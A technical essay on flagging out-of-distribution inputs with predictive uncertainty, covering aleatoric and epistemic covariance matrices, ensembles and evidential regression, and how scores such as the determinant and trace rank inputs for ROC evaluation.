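# Flagging out-of-distribution inputs with predictive uncertainty: determinant scores and their ROC evaluation

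## Unfamiliar inputs and the kinds of uncertainty

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying inputs that are unlike the data a machine-learning model learned from. For example, a network that learned to steer from daytime video may be given video of a road at night, and a network that learned to sort photographs into cats and dogs may be given a photograph of an aeroplane. In both cases the model returns an answer in its usual format, with no sign that it is a guess. One common remedy is to use a model that reports an uncertainty with each prediction, and to treat an input as suspect when that uncertainty is unusually high. When a model predicts a single number, the uncertainty can be a single number too. A model that predicts several quantities at once reports a table called the covariance matrix, which has to be reduced to one score, often its determinant, before it can be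 compared with a threshold.

### In and out of distribution

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training inputs, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. This definition is hard to apply to any one input because we only have samples from that distribution. By convention, benchmark builders treat the test images that came with the training set as in-distribution and images from another source as OOD.

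Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, describe cases that this convention does not settle. They brightened test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and gave them to a trained network. Accuracy was 93.7% on the originals and fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as brightness increased. These results do not identify the brightness at which the images leave the distribution. They also cite earlier work showing that even ordinary test images almost never lie geometrically between the training images, so that, strictly speaking, only the training images are indisputably in-distribution.

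Inputs can become unfamiliar in two ways. A covariate shift changes the inputs but not the correct answer, as when a cartoon of a dog replaces a photograph of one. A semantic shift introduces a new class, so none of the answers available to the model is correct. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, treat the two shifts as separate axes, since a test set can show both at once. For example, photographs of places differ in both content and appearance from the training images of a network that learned to name objects. The distinction applies less neatly when the model predicts positions or other measurements. An object of a kind absent from training is then the closest equivalent to a new class, but its position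 may still have a correct answer.

Researchers disagree about whether covariate shift should count as OOD. *COOkeD* (2025), which presents an ensemble method for OOD detection, treats covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution because a classifier should be able to handle them. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some covariate shifts damage an input so badly that the model's task no longer makes sense, and that the prediction should then be discarded. The definition above counts both shifts as OOD, which is more useful for a model with no classes.

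Near OOD inputs closely resemble the training inputs, while far OOD inputs hardly resemble them at all. For example, in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) tested networks that estimate a person's age from a photograph of the face. They used the faces of drawings, dolls and animals as near OOD inputs, and general pictures of objects and places as far OOD inputs. Usage varies. *COOkeD* reserves "near" for new classes in a familiar visual style, while *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) measures both kinds of shift in levels. Using levels seems more accurate, because there is no natural gap between near and far.

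### Unfamiliar, wrong, ambiguous

Someone who wants a model to flag inputs may mean unfamiliar inputs, inputs the model gets wrong, or inputs whose answer is ambiguous. People often confuse these targets. Paplhám and colleagues built a small regression problem that separates them. One input variable predicts one output, and the true curve, the noise around it and the density of the training points are all known exactly. The predictor is a ridge regression (a linear fit with a penalty on large coefficients), trained once. In one region, the true curve oscillates fast and the predictor misses it, though there is little noise. In another, training points are scarce. In a third, the curve is slow and easy to follow, but the outcome is very noisy. The researchers then worked out which 20% of inputs an ideal score for each target would reject, and the selections largely differed.

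Even the best possible predictor makes large errors in the noisy region, so a large error there doesn't show that the model is bad. Regret is the part of a model's expected loss that the best possible predictor would avoid. It is high in the first region, where the curve oscillates, and low in the noisy region, where only the noise is large.

Photographs supply more homely cases:

- Unfamiliar only: one of Guérin and colleagues' cats, at the highest brightness, which still has one right answer and still gets it from the network, even though the network fails on most images that bright.
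- Wrong only: a clear, unaltered photograph from the usual source that the network nonetheless mislabels. Guérin and colleagues show an unaltered test image of a frog that goes wrong in this way.
- Ambiguous only: a photograph of a desk with a screen and a coffee mug on it, which Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, take from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. "Desk", "screen" and "coffee mug" are all among the permitted labels. The image belongs to the training collection, and a model that answers "desk" has made no mistake.

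Unfamiliar inputs and errors do overlap. Under semantic shift, the classifier misclassifies every unfamiliar input because it has no label for the input's class. Guérin and colleagues go further and argue that a safety monitor's purpose is to catch errors, and that unfamiliarity is only a proxy for them. That is a fair point about safety monitors, but the proxy is still useful because errors can be identified only where the correct answers are available.

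### Aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty

Total uncertainty combines aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. More training data could reduce epistemic uncertainty but would not remove aleatoric uncertainty.

Mucsányi and colleagues illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with an image of a partly hidden handwritten number that could be 41 or 11. More images like it would only confirm that both answers occur. They illustrate epistemic uncertainty with a few training points and several boundaries that separate them equally well. The boundaries agree near the points but differ elsewhere. This suggests measuring epistemic uncertainty by training several models for the same task, called an ensemble, and checking how much their predictions differ at a given input.

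Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model of analysis, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes. A coin toss is the standard example of chance, yet somebody who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, points out that in practice, measuring an additional feature can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For example, if a digit is ambiguous because part of it is hidden, uncovering that part removes the ambiguity.

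Saying that more training data could reduce epistemic uncertainty also assumes that the data are of the right kind. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which no amount of further data from the deployment distribution removes the uncertainty, while a single observation obtained by another route removes all of it. The uncertainty is not aleatoric, but collecting more of the same data does not reduce it. This matters a good deal for unfamiliar inputs because more daytime video, for example, may not reduce a car's uncertainty about night roads.

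Researchers even disagree about what counts as high epistemic uncertainty. Suppose that only two models remain plausible, and each is fully certain of a different answer. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, points out that epistemic uncertainty is then high if defined by disagreement between the models, but almost zero if defined by the number of plausible models left. Scores built on covariance matrices fit the first definition because they measure how far apart the models' predictions are, regardless of how many models remain.

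Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, define total uncertainty as the loss a learner should expect given what it has learned. The aleatoric part is the loss that would remain if the learner predicted from the true distribution of outcomes, and the epistemic part is the rest. For a Bayesian model (one that keeps a probability distribution over its parameters) under squared loss, the epistemic part equals the variance of the predicted mean across the plausible models, which is the model's own estimate of its regret.

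Most uncertainty-based flagging rests on the hypothesis that epistemic uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs. The reasoning is that plausible models have to agree where there are training data but can disagree elsewhere. *Teaching Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning through Use Cases* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) includes a classroom exercise on this idea, in which students train an ensemble of five networks on noisy samples of a sine curve between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, then make predictions out to $-2\pi$ and $2\pi$. Outside the training range, the predictions should spread further apart and be badly wrong.

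The same exercise shows why the kind of uncertainty matters. The standard deviation of the noise is $0.15/(1+e^{-x})$, which is about 0.006 at the left end of the training range and 0.144 at the right end, about 23 times as much. Inputs at both ends are equally familiar, but a score that measured only aleatoric uncertainty would rank those at the right end as far more suspect.

Valdenegro-Toro warns that students will find some OOD inputs with low uncertainty, and attributes this to imperfect models. Li and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental, because a classifier's uncertainty is about which label to give, not whether the input came from outside the training distribution. If they are right, better estimates of epistemic uncertainty would not solve the problem.

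### From one variance to a covariance matrix

Suppose a model uses a camera image of a table to predict the position of a ball, which lies $u$ centimetres to the right of a corner and $v$ centimetres away from the camera. The model gives a best estimate $(\bar u, \bar v)$ and indicates how far off it may be.

The variance of $u$ is the expected squared deviation from its mean, $E[(u-\bar u)^2]$, and likewise for $v$. The covariance of the pair is the expected product of the two deviations, $E[(u-\bar u)(v-\bar v)]$. It is positive if the ball tends to lie farther right than predicted whenever it lies farther away than predicted, negative if the deviations tend to go opposite ways, and zero if neither pattern holds. The covariance matrix puts the variances on the diagonal and the covariance in the other two places, for example

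$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

with entries in square centimetres. The standard deviations are the square roots of the diagonal, about 2.2 cm sideways and 1.4 cm in depth.

A covariance matrix of this kind has a picture, an ellipse around the predicted position. Writing $y$ for a possible position and $\mu$ for the predicted one, the ellipse consists of the points where

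$$(y-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (y-\mu) = 1.$$

For the matrix above, the ellipse's long axis runs two centimetres to the right for every centimetre away from the camera, and extends about 2.45 cm either side of the centre. The short axis is perpendicular to it and extends 1 cm either side. The squares of those lengths, 6 and 1, are the matrix's eigenvalues, which are the variances along its principal directions. If the predictive distribution is a two-dimensional Gaussian (bell curve), the ellipse holds about 39% of the probability. An ellipse roughly two and a half times as long and as wide holds 95%.

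Setting the covariance to zero while keeping both variances the same turns the ellipse upright and increases its area from about 7.7 to 9.9 square centimetres. Anyone who looked only at the two variances would miss this difference.

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty each have a matrix of their own, and the matrix for total uncertainty is their sum. Say the prediction comes from an ensemble of two models. One puts the ball at $(2, 1)$ from their average and the other at $(-2, -1)$, and both allow for blur in the image with a variance of 1 in each coordinate and no covariance. Then

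$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The aleatoric ellipse is a circle of radius 1 cm. The epistemic ellipse is a line segment, because two models' predictions can differ only along the line that joins them. The long axis of the total ellipse therefore lies along that line.

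### The procedure in five steps

Li and colleagues describe a general scheme for detectors built on a trained model, in which a function assigns each input a single number and a threshold on that number determines whether the input is flagged as out-of-distribution. When the number is computed from a covariance matrix, the procedure has five steps, each requiring a decision.

1. An input arrives. The decision comes earlier, when somebody settles what counts as familiar and, for a trial of the method, which OOD inputs to include: near or far, altered or of a new kind.
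2. The model turns the input into a predictive distribution. Here the choice is among ways of getting one, such as an ensemble, a network with probability distributions in place of fixed weights, or a single network with an extra output for the variance.
3. A covariance matrix summarises that distribution. The user picks the aleatoric, the epistemic or the total matrix. Something always gets lost at this point, since a distribution with two separate clusters and one with a single broad hump can have the same matrix.
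4. A formula reduces the matrix to a single score. The determinant, which grows with the area of the ellipse, is one candidate, and the trace, the sum of the variances, is another. The two can rank the same inputs differently, and Hofman and colleagues stress that the choice of measure determines which inputs a system flags.
5. The system compares the score with a threshold and flags the input if the score is higher. A low threshold catches more OOD inputs and raises more false alarms. In a trial, as *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) sets it out, the evaluator labels in-distribution inputs 0 and OOD inputs 1 and plots the ROC curve, which covers all thresholds at once. A system in service has to run on one threshold, and whoever sets it has usually not seen the OOD inputs it will face.

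## How a model attaches a covariance matrix to a prediction

In the ball example, the total covariance matrix was the sum of an aleatoric matrix and an epistemic one. That sum follows from the law of total covariance, which applies to every method in this section. The methods differ in how they obtain the two parts.

### The law of total covariance

Suppose an ensemble has $M$ members, and that for a given input member $m$ predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a noise covariance $\Sigma_m$. Write $\bar\mu$ for the average of the means. If each member is equally plausible, the covariance of the outcome $y$ is

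$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}[y]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\Sigma_m}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^\top}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The total covariance is the sum of an aleatoric part, which is the average of the members' noise covariances, and an epistemic part, which is the covariance of their mean predictions. Writing the deviation $y-\bar\mu$ as $(y-\mu_m)+(\mu_m-\bar\mu)$, expanding its outer product and averaging gives these two parts plus cross terms. The cross terms vanish because $y-\mu_m$ averages to zero within each member's distribution.

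Take three members that predict $(0,0)$, $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, each with noise variance 0.5 in both coordinates and no covariance. Their average is $(1,1)$, so the deviations are $(-1,-1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Multiplying each deviation by its own transpose, adding the results and dividing by three gives

$$\frac{1}{3}\left[\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\right]=\begin{pmatrix}2/3&1/3\\1/3&2/3\end{pmatrix}.$$

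Adding the noise gives the total:

$$\begin{pmatrix}7/6&1/3\\1/3&7/6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1/2&0\\0&1/2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2/3&1/3\\1/3&2/3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The noise has the same variance in every direction, while the disagreement has variance 1 along the diagonal where both coordinates rise together and 1/3 perpendicular to it.

Some software divides by $M-1$ instead of $M$, which here would give an epistemic matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 1/2 off it. If every input gets the same number of members, this multiplies all the epistemic matrices by the same constant and does not change their ranking. It can change a ranking by total uncertainty, because it increases the epistemic part but not the noise.

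The epistemic part depends only on the members' means. Suppose two members both predict $(0,0)$, one with noise variance 0.1 in each coordinate and the other with 10. They disagree badly about the noise, yet the epistemic matrix is zero, and the average noise variance of 5.05 all counts as aleatoric. Malinin, Chervontsev and colleagues (2020), in *Regression Prior Networks*, want an ensemble's members to differ in both mean and covariance on unfamiliar inputs, but the epistemic matrix misses the differences in covariance. They also consider the mutual information between the outcome and the parameters of its distribution, which reflects both kinds of disagreement but has no tractable formula for a regression ensemble. Variances have another drawback, they point out, because they depend on the scale of the predictions. A model that estimates distance from a photograph may report larger variances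 for a landscape than for a kitchen even when the landscape is no less familiar.

### A network that outputs the matrix

A single network can produce a covariance matrix if it has enough outputs. It can't simply output the entries one by one, because a covariance matrix has to be symmetric and no direction may have negative variance. The usual solution is to output a lower triangular matrix $L$, called a Cholesky factor, and compute $\Sigma = LL^\top$. For two predicted quantities, with raw network outputs $a$, $b$ and $c$,

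$$L=\begin{pmatrix}e^{a}&0\\b&e^{c}\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma=LL^\top=\begin{pmatrix}e^{2a}&b\,e^{a}\\b\,e^{a}&b^2+e^{2c}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The exponentials keep the diagonal of $L$ positive, so any values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ give a valid covariance matrix. The ball's total matrix, with variances 5 and 2 and covariance 2, corresponds to $a\approx0.80$, $b\approx0.89$ and $c\approx0.09$. Predicting $n$ quantities takes $n$ outputs for the means and $n(n+1)/2$ for the factor, so a network with ten targets needs 65 outputs. Malinin and colleagues' networks parameterize the inverse covariance matrix instead, which is more numerically stable during training.

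Training usually minimises the negative log-likelihood of the observed outcomes under a Gaussian, which up to a constant is

$$\tfrac12\log|\Sigma|+\tfrac12(y-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu).$$

The first term of the loss penalises a large covariance matrix, and the second penalises errors that are large compared with the spread the matrix predicts. The loss is lowest when the matrix matches the typical size and direction of the network's errors.

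*Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert and Lavin, 2021) points out that a training set normally holds one outcome per input, so the network is fitting a whole distribution to a single point. It learns a sensible spread only because similar inputs lead to similar outputs, which in effect pools neighbouring points. A network that is too flexible can pass through each point and shrink the variance, while one that is too stiff adds its own misfit to the noise in the matrix. Where data are missing, the stiff network will probably interpolate and understate its uncertainty. I would therefore call the matrix from a single network an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty only if we assume the network fits well.

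### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

Computing an epistemic matrix from the law of total covariance requires more than one set of network weights. An ensemble provides these by training several networks, each from different random initial weights. The formula above combines the means and noise matrices that the networks predict for a new input. If the networks output only means, the ensemble yields an epistemic matrix but no aleatoric one.

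Monte Carlo dropout gets varied predictions from a single trained network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step during training. Developers usually disable it after training. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same input through the network several times with a new random selection each time, and treat the passes as members of an ensemble.

The survey *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021) describes ensembles and dropout as ways to approximate an average over all the weights that are plausible given the training data. The quality of the approximation depends on the sample of weights, and a sample with little variety understates the disagreement. In an example with three species of iris, the survey tests a 50-member ensemble and a network with 50 dropout passes on a flower whose measurements are far from all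 the training examples and about equally distant from each species. Both methods were less certain than usual but still gave two of the species higher probability than the third.

The other problem is that each extra ensemble member or forward pass repeats the computation, so a method that needs only one network and one pass is attractive.

### Evidential regression

In evidential regression, a single network predicts a distribution over the possible means and noise levels, as if it were describing an ensemble without training one. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, introduced it for a single predicted quantity. Meinert and Lavin extended it to several quantities with the normal-inverse-Wishart distribution, which works in two stages:

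$$\Sigma\sim\mathcal W^{-1}(\Psi,\nu),\qquad \mu\mid\Sigma\sim\mathcal N(\mu_0,\Sigma/\kappa).$$

The inverse-Wishart distribution $\mathcal W^{-1}$ is a distribution over covariance matrices. A noise matrix $\Sigma$ comes from it first, and then a mean $\mu$ comes from a Gaussian centred on $\mu_0$, whose spread is the noise matrix divided by $\kappa$. The network supplies $\mu_0$, a Cholesky factor for $\Psi$, and the numbers $\nu$ and $\kappa$. For $n$ predicted quantities and $\nu>n+1$, the results are

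$$\underbrace{E[\mu]=\mu_0}_{\text{prediction}},\qquad \underbrace{E[\Sigma]=\frac{\Psi}{\nu-n-1}}_{\text{aleatoric}},\qquad \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}[\mu]=\frac{\Psi}{\kappa(\nu-n-1)}}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

So the epistemic matrix is the aleatoric matrix divided by $\kappa$. Amini and colleagues interpret the corresponding number in their version as a count of "virtual observations" behind the predicted mean, by analogy with a sample average, whose variance falls as the sample grows. With $\kappa=4$, the predicted mean is treated like an average of four measurements.

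Because $\kappa$ is a single number, the two ellipses always have the same orientation and proportions and differ only in size. This model can't reproduce the three-member ensemble above, whose noise is round and whose disagreement is elongated. An evidential network can assign high epistemic uncertainty to an input, but that uncertainty can be greater for the ball's depth than for its sideways position only if the noise is also greater in depth.

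### Does the evidence measure knowledge?

Meinert and Lavin's main criticism concerns training. Nobody observes $\mu$ or $\Sigma$, only outcomes, so the loss comes from averaging over both. That average is a multivariate Student t-distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails. It depends on $\kappa$ and $\Psi$ only through the product

$$\frac{1+\kappa}{\kappa}\,\Psi.$$

For any matrix $A$ and fixed $\nu$, the pairs ($\kappa=1$, $\Psi=A$) and ($\kappa=4$, $\Psi=1.6A$) both give the product $(1+1/\kappa)\Psi=2A$, so they fit every possible data set equally well. Moving from the first pair to the second multiplies the aleatoric matrix by 1.6 and the epistemic matrix by 0.4. The total matrix does not change, because it equals the product divided by $\nu-n-1$. The likelihood therefore constrains total uncertainty but does not determine how to split it, which is a much bigger problem for an epistemic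 score than for a total one.

Amini and colleagues add a penalty to the loss, equal to the prediction error times the amount of evidence, to reduce evidence where the network is wrong. The penalty does break the tie, but Meinert and Lavin show that the network can lower it without increasing the rest of the loss, by sending $\kappa$ towards zero and shrinking $\Psi$ to compensate. Epistemic uncertainty then becomes much larger than aleatoric uncertainty, whatever the data are like. In practice, numerical instability stops training before $\kappa$ reaches zero, but this gives little reason to trust the value at which it stops.

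Meinert and Lavin link the two evidence numbers by setting $\nu=r\kappa$, where the user chooses the constant $r$. The data can then determine $\kappa$, because $\nu$ controls how heavy the tails are. However, the overall ratio of the two uncertainties depends on $r$, so only differences between inputs are meaningful. Tails are also hard to estimate. In simulations where the true values were known, Meinert and Lavin found that fits to small samples gave biased values of $\nu$. Noise that really is heavy-tailed would presumably lower $\nu$ however many training examples there were.

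The two papers also disagree about unfamiliar inputs. Amini and colleagues trained on a noisy cubic curve between $-4$ and $4$, tested from $-6$ to $6$, and found that epistemic uncertainty grew outside the training range. Meinert and Lavin object that a network cannot identify rising uncertainty where it has no training data. They instead placed 300 points around a noisy circle, densely on one side and sparsely on the other, and trained 100 networks. On the whole, $\nu$ dipped where points were sparse, though not in every network. With more data the dip disappeared, and with less the networks overfitted. This is some evidence that $\nu$ can indicate sparse data within the training range, but not that it can flag inputs outside that range.

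Ye, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression*, found a different fault in the functions that keep evidence above its lower limit. These functions flatten out near the limit, so the training signal there shrinks towards zero. A network that starts out with very low evidence for a training example can barely raise it, including in the multivariate version. Low evidence may then reflect stalled training rather than a lack of data. Ye and colleagues demonstrated the problem by deliberately starting networks in the flat region, so their demonstration doesn't show how often ordinary training ends up there. They propose an extra loss term that keeps the training signal from vanishing.

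Supporters of the method have mostly replied with results and modifications, without disputing the algebra. Ulmer and colleagues acknowledge that well-behaved uncertainty can be hard to get from evidential networks, and list three remedies. The first is to train on examples of OOD inputs, as Malinin and colleagues do. On those inputs, their loss pushes the network back to a prior that carries very little evidence and takes its mean and spread from the training outcomes. This directly trains the network to lower its evidence, but somebody has to choose the examples, and later inputs may differ from them. The second is distillation, which trains a single network to imitate a real ensemble's spread of predictions. The third is to compute the evidence from an estimate of how densely the training data cover the area around an input. All three give the evidence a source other than the likelihood,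 which seems to me the right response to the criticism.

### Two recent uses

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Trust It or Not*, attached an evidential head called Trust3R to MASt3R, a network that takes a pair of images and predicts a three-dimensional position for each pixel. They froze the original network and trained only the added parts. Each point gets its own three-by-three covariance matrix, which describes how its coordinates vary together but not how neighbouring points do. Their loss penalises evidence in proportion to the squared error, so Meinert and Lavin's objection about shrinking $\kappa$ seems to apply here too.

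Trust3R was evaluated on whether the points it marked as uncertain were the badly placed ones. The main statistic, AURC, summarises the error among the points that remain as the most uncertain ones are discarded, so lower is better. On indoor scenes from the ScanNet++ collection, Trust3R scored 0.123, against 0.165 for MASt3R's built-in confidence score. Averaged over three collections, an ensemble of five networks scored better than Trust3R (0.299 against 0.386) but took 317 milliseconds per image pair instead of 81. Dropout with 16 passes was both slower and worse.

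Allowing covariance between the coordinates made almost no difference on ScanNet++, which resembles the training scenes, but lowered AURC from 0.321 to 0.304 on the less familiar ETH3D collection. The epistemic score also ranked errors slightly better on ETH3D, with an AURC of 0.304 against 0.306 for the total score and 0.318 for the aleatoric score. The three rankings would have been identical if $\kappa$ had been the same at every point, so $\kappa$ must carry some information about errors, but this doesn't show that it can detect unfamiliar inputs.

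*PRESCRIBE* (Cheng, Chi and colleagues, 2025) predicts how gene activity in a cell changes when experimenters alter a gene that is absent from the training data. It uses a density estimator to measure how close the altered gene lies to those in the training set, and this measurement sets the evidence for the prediction. In a test on pairs of genes, the model's confidence fell as the number of unseen genes in the pair rose from zero to two, as a measure of familiarity should. The method depends on the network's internal representation placing unfamiliar genes away from familiar ones.

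Cheng and colleagues also report accuracy gains of over 3% from discarding the least confident predictions. These gains are harder to judge because, in their control, discarding a random 5% of predictions lowered the correlation between predicted and true gene activity from 0.58 to 0.53, when it should have changed little on average. Removing a loss term that counters vanishing gradients at low evidence lowered the same correlation to 0.22, which supports Ye and colleagues' diagnosis.

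### When the matrix is singular

A covariance matrix is singular if its variance is zero in at least one direction. Its ellipse is then flat, and its determinant is zero. A matrix can be singular for reasons unrelated to how much the model has learned.

One reason is having too few ensemble members. The members' deviations from their average add up to zero, so the last deviation follows from the others. With $M$ members, the rank of the epistemic matrix (the number of independent directions with nonzero variance) is therefore at most $M-1$. Two members always give a line, as with the ball. Three members are enough for two quantities, as the worked example shows, provided their predictions don't fall on one line. Five members predicting ten quantities leave at least six directions with no variance, on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

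Adding ensemble members fixes a rank-deficient covariance matrix, and with dropout this only requires more forward passes. The total covariance matrix usually has full rank already because it includes noise with positive variance in every direction. Evidential regression also avoids the problem, since a Cholesky factor with a positive diagonal always gives a full-rank matrix.

More members do not help when the predicted quantities are class probabilities. Duan, Caffo and colleagues (2023), in *Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, apply the law of total covariance to classifiers by writing the correct class as a vector with a 1 in its place and 0 elsewhere. If $\bar p$ is the vector of average predicted probabilities, the total matrix is

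$$\operatorname{Diag}(\bar p)-\bar p\,\bar p^\top,$$

where $\operatorname{Diag}(\bar p)$ has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 this is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.21&-0.14&-0.07\\-0.14&0.16&-0.02\\-0.07&-0.02&0.09\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row of the covariance matrix sums to zero because the class probabilities sum to one. An increase in one class must be offset by decreases in the others, so there is no variance in the direction where all classes increase equally. The same holds for the covariance of an ensemble's predicted probabilities, however many members the ensemble has.

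In Duan and colleagues' evidential classifier, the aleatoric and epistemic matrices are both multiples of this one, with a ratio set by the total evidence, so all three are singular for every input. Duan and colleagues add up the diagonal to get one number per input, which here is 0.46.

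## Reducing the covariance matrix to one number

Setting a threshold requires a score that puts all inputs in a single order, but positive definite covariance matrices (those with some variance in every direction) have only a partial order, as Geinitz, Furrer and Sain (2012) point out in *MMANOVA*. One matrix is greater than another if it has at least as much variance in every direction, so its ellipse contains the other's. Often neither ellipse contains the other, so the two matrices cannot be ranked.

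Suppose that for two images of the table, the model's matrices for the ball are

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0.25\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1.2&0\\0&1.2\end{pmatrix},$$

or diag(4, 0.25) and diag(1.2, 1.2) for short. The first ellipse extends 2 cm to either side but only 0.5 cm in depth. The second is a circle with a radius of about 1.1 cm. The model is less sure of the ball's sideways position in the first image and less sure of its depth in the second. Which image is more uncertain overall depends on how much weight each direction gets.

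The usual scores all preserve the partial order, so a matrix never scores lower than one whose ellipse lies inside its own. Two scores can rank a pair of inputs in opposite orders only when each input's matrix has the larger variance in some direction.

### The determinant

For two predicted quantities, the determinant is the product of the variances minus the square of the covariance. The ball's total matrix from earlier, with variances 5 and 2 and covariance 2, has determinant $5\times2-2^2=6$. For any number of quantities, the determinant is also the product of the matrix's eigenvalues, which here are 6 and 1. In 1932, the statistician Samuel Wilks proposed the determinant of a covariance matrix as a measure of spread and called it the generalised variance.

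The ellipse's half-lengths are the square roots of the eigenvalues, so its area is proportional to the square root of the determinant. *Among-site variability in the stochastic dynamics of East African coral reefs* (2016), which uses determinants to compare sources of variation between reefs, gives the general formula for $n$ quantities:

$$\text{volume}=S_n\sqrt{\det\Sigma},$$

where $S_n$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1, which is $\pi$ in two dimensions and $4\pi/3$ in three.

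Pronzato, Wynn and Zhigljavsky (2014), in *Extended generalised variances, with applications*, describe the determinant in terms of triangle areas, which suits ensembles. If three points are drawn at random from a distribution over the table, the squared area of the triangle they form is on average 1.5 times the determinant of the distribution's covariance matrix. For a three-member ensemble, the determinant of the epistemic matrix is $4/27$ of the squared area of the triangle formed by the predictions. The members in the earlier example predicted $(0,0)$, $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, which form a triangle with area 1.5, so the determinant is $1/3$. If the three predictions lie nearly on a line, the triangle has almost no area and the determinant is close to zero, even if the predictions are far apart.

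The determinant also appears in the entropy of a Gaussian, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is:

$$H=\frac n2\log(2\pi e)+\frac12\log\det\Sigma.$$

The first term is the same for every input, so the determinant, its logarithm, the ellipse's area and the Gaussian entropy all rank inputs identically and give the same ROC curve. For the ball, $H\approx3.73$ nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms).

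The formula is exact only for a Gaussian. For other distributions it gives an upper bound, because the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given covariance matrix. An ensemble's predictive distribution is a mixture of its members' distributions, and its entropy can be much lower than this bound, for example when two members each predict the ball's position with little uncertainty but disagree about where it is.

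### The trace and the largest eigenvalue

The trace of the total matrix is the expected squared distance between the prediction and the outcome under the model's predictive distribution. The largest eigenvalue is the variance in the most uncertain direction. For the two images, the determinants are 1 and 1.44, but the traces are 4.25 and 2.4, and the largest eigenvalues are 4 and 1.2. If each score's threshold lies between its values for the two images, the determinant would flag only the second image, while the trace and the largest eigenvalue would each flag only the first.

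All three scores belong to a family that the statistician Jack Kiefer introduced in 1974 for choosing between experiments. Pronzato and colleagues write it as

$$\varphi_p(\Sigma)=\left(\frac1n\operatorname{trace}(\Sigma^p)\right)^{1/p},$$

with limits taken at zero and infinity. Each member is a kind of average of the eigenvalues, and a lower $p$ gives the small eigenvalues more influence.

| $p$ | Score | diag(4, 0.25) | diag(1.2, 1.2) |
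|---|---|---|---|
| $\infty$ | Largest eigenvalue | 4 | 1.2 |
| 1 | Mean eigenvalue (trace divided by $n$) | 2.125 | 1.2 |
| 0 | Geometric mean ($n$th root of the determinant) | 1 | 1.2 |
| $-1$ | Harmonic mean | 0.47 | 1.2 |
| $-\infty$ | Smallest eigenvalue | 0.25 | 1.2 |

The ranking of the two images reverses at about $p=0.19$. Robotics researchers use the same family to choose where a robot should go next, and *RAVEN* (2026), a drone exploration system, uses the versions with $p=1$ and $p=0$. In this literature, "D-optimality" always refers to the determinant, but "A-optimality" means the trace in *A Survey on Active Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2022) and the harmonic mean in *A General Relationship between Optimality Criteria and Connectivity Indices for Active Graph-SLAM* (2021).

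### Changing the units

Suppose we switch the ball's depth from centimetres to millimetres but leave its sideways position in centimetres. Every depth variance grows by a factor of 100 and every covariance by a factor of 10, so the two matrices become diag(4, 25) and diag(1.2, 120).

| Score | Both in cm | Depth in mm |
|---|---|---|
| Determinant | 1 and 1.44 | 100 and 144 |
| Trace | 4.25 and 2.4 | 29 and 121.2 |
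| Largest eigenvalue | 4 and 1.2 | 25 and 120 |

Both determinants grow by the same factor, so the second image still scores higher. The order by trace has reversed, as has the order by largest eigenvalue, although nothing about the model or the images has changed. In general, if a matrix $A$ converts the old outputs to the new ones, then

$$\det(A\Sigma A^\top)=(\det A)^2\det\Sigma,$$

and the factor $(\det A)^2$ is the same for every input. This covers rotations of the axes and any other invertible linear change as well as changes of unit.

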